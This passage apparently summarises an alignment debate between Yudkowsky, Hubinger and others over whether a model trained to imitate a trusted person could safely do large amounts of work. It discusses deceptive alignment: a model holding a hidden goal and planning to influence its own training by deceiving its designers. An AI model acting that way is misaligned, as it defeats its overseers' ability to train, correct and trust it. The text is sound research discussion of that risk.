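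A trustworthy target may not be enough, because the copy also has to be accurate. In the discussion's example, researchers train a model to imitate Bob, a man they trust, then run many copies of it to do an enormous amount of work. Yudkowsky objected that imperfect copies would become deadly at that scale, and that sufficiently accurate ones would arrive years too late. Hubinger agreed that a model that merely behaves like Bob is not safe to use this way, since it might have another goal that happens to produce similar behavior. He was relying on a model whose goal is imitation, and believed that some simple kinds of agent could pursue that goal safely.

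Another participant suggested that such a model could be far-sighted about its task but not about its own training. If Bob were planning a bridge that takes ten years to build, his imitator would plan ten years ahead for the bridge but would make no plans to influence how training changes its weights. Deceptive alignment requires plans to influence training, so the imitator could still lack a reason to deceive its designers.

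Another critic thought this separation was very unlikely to arise by default. To reach distant outcomes, a model would normally reason about distant consequences, then develop goals about some of them, which would give it an incentive to deceive. Hubinger agreed that this might happen by default, but not that it had to. The critic pointed out that a capable imitator already has a lot of planning ability, and that training only has to keep it honest enough to give good answers on the training examples. Hubinger replied that finding a training process that avoids this danger was the hardest part of his proposal.
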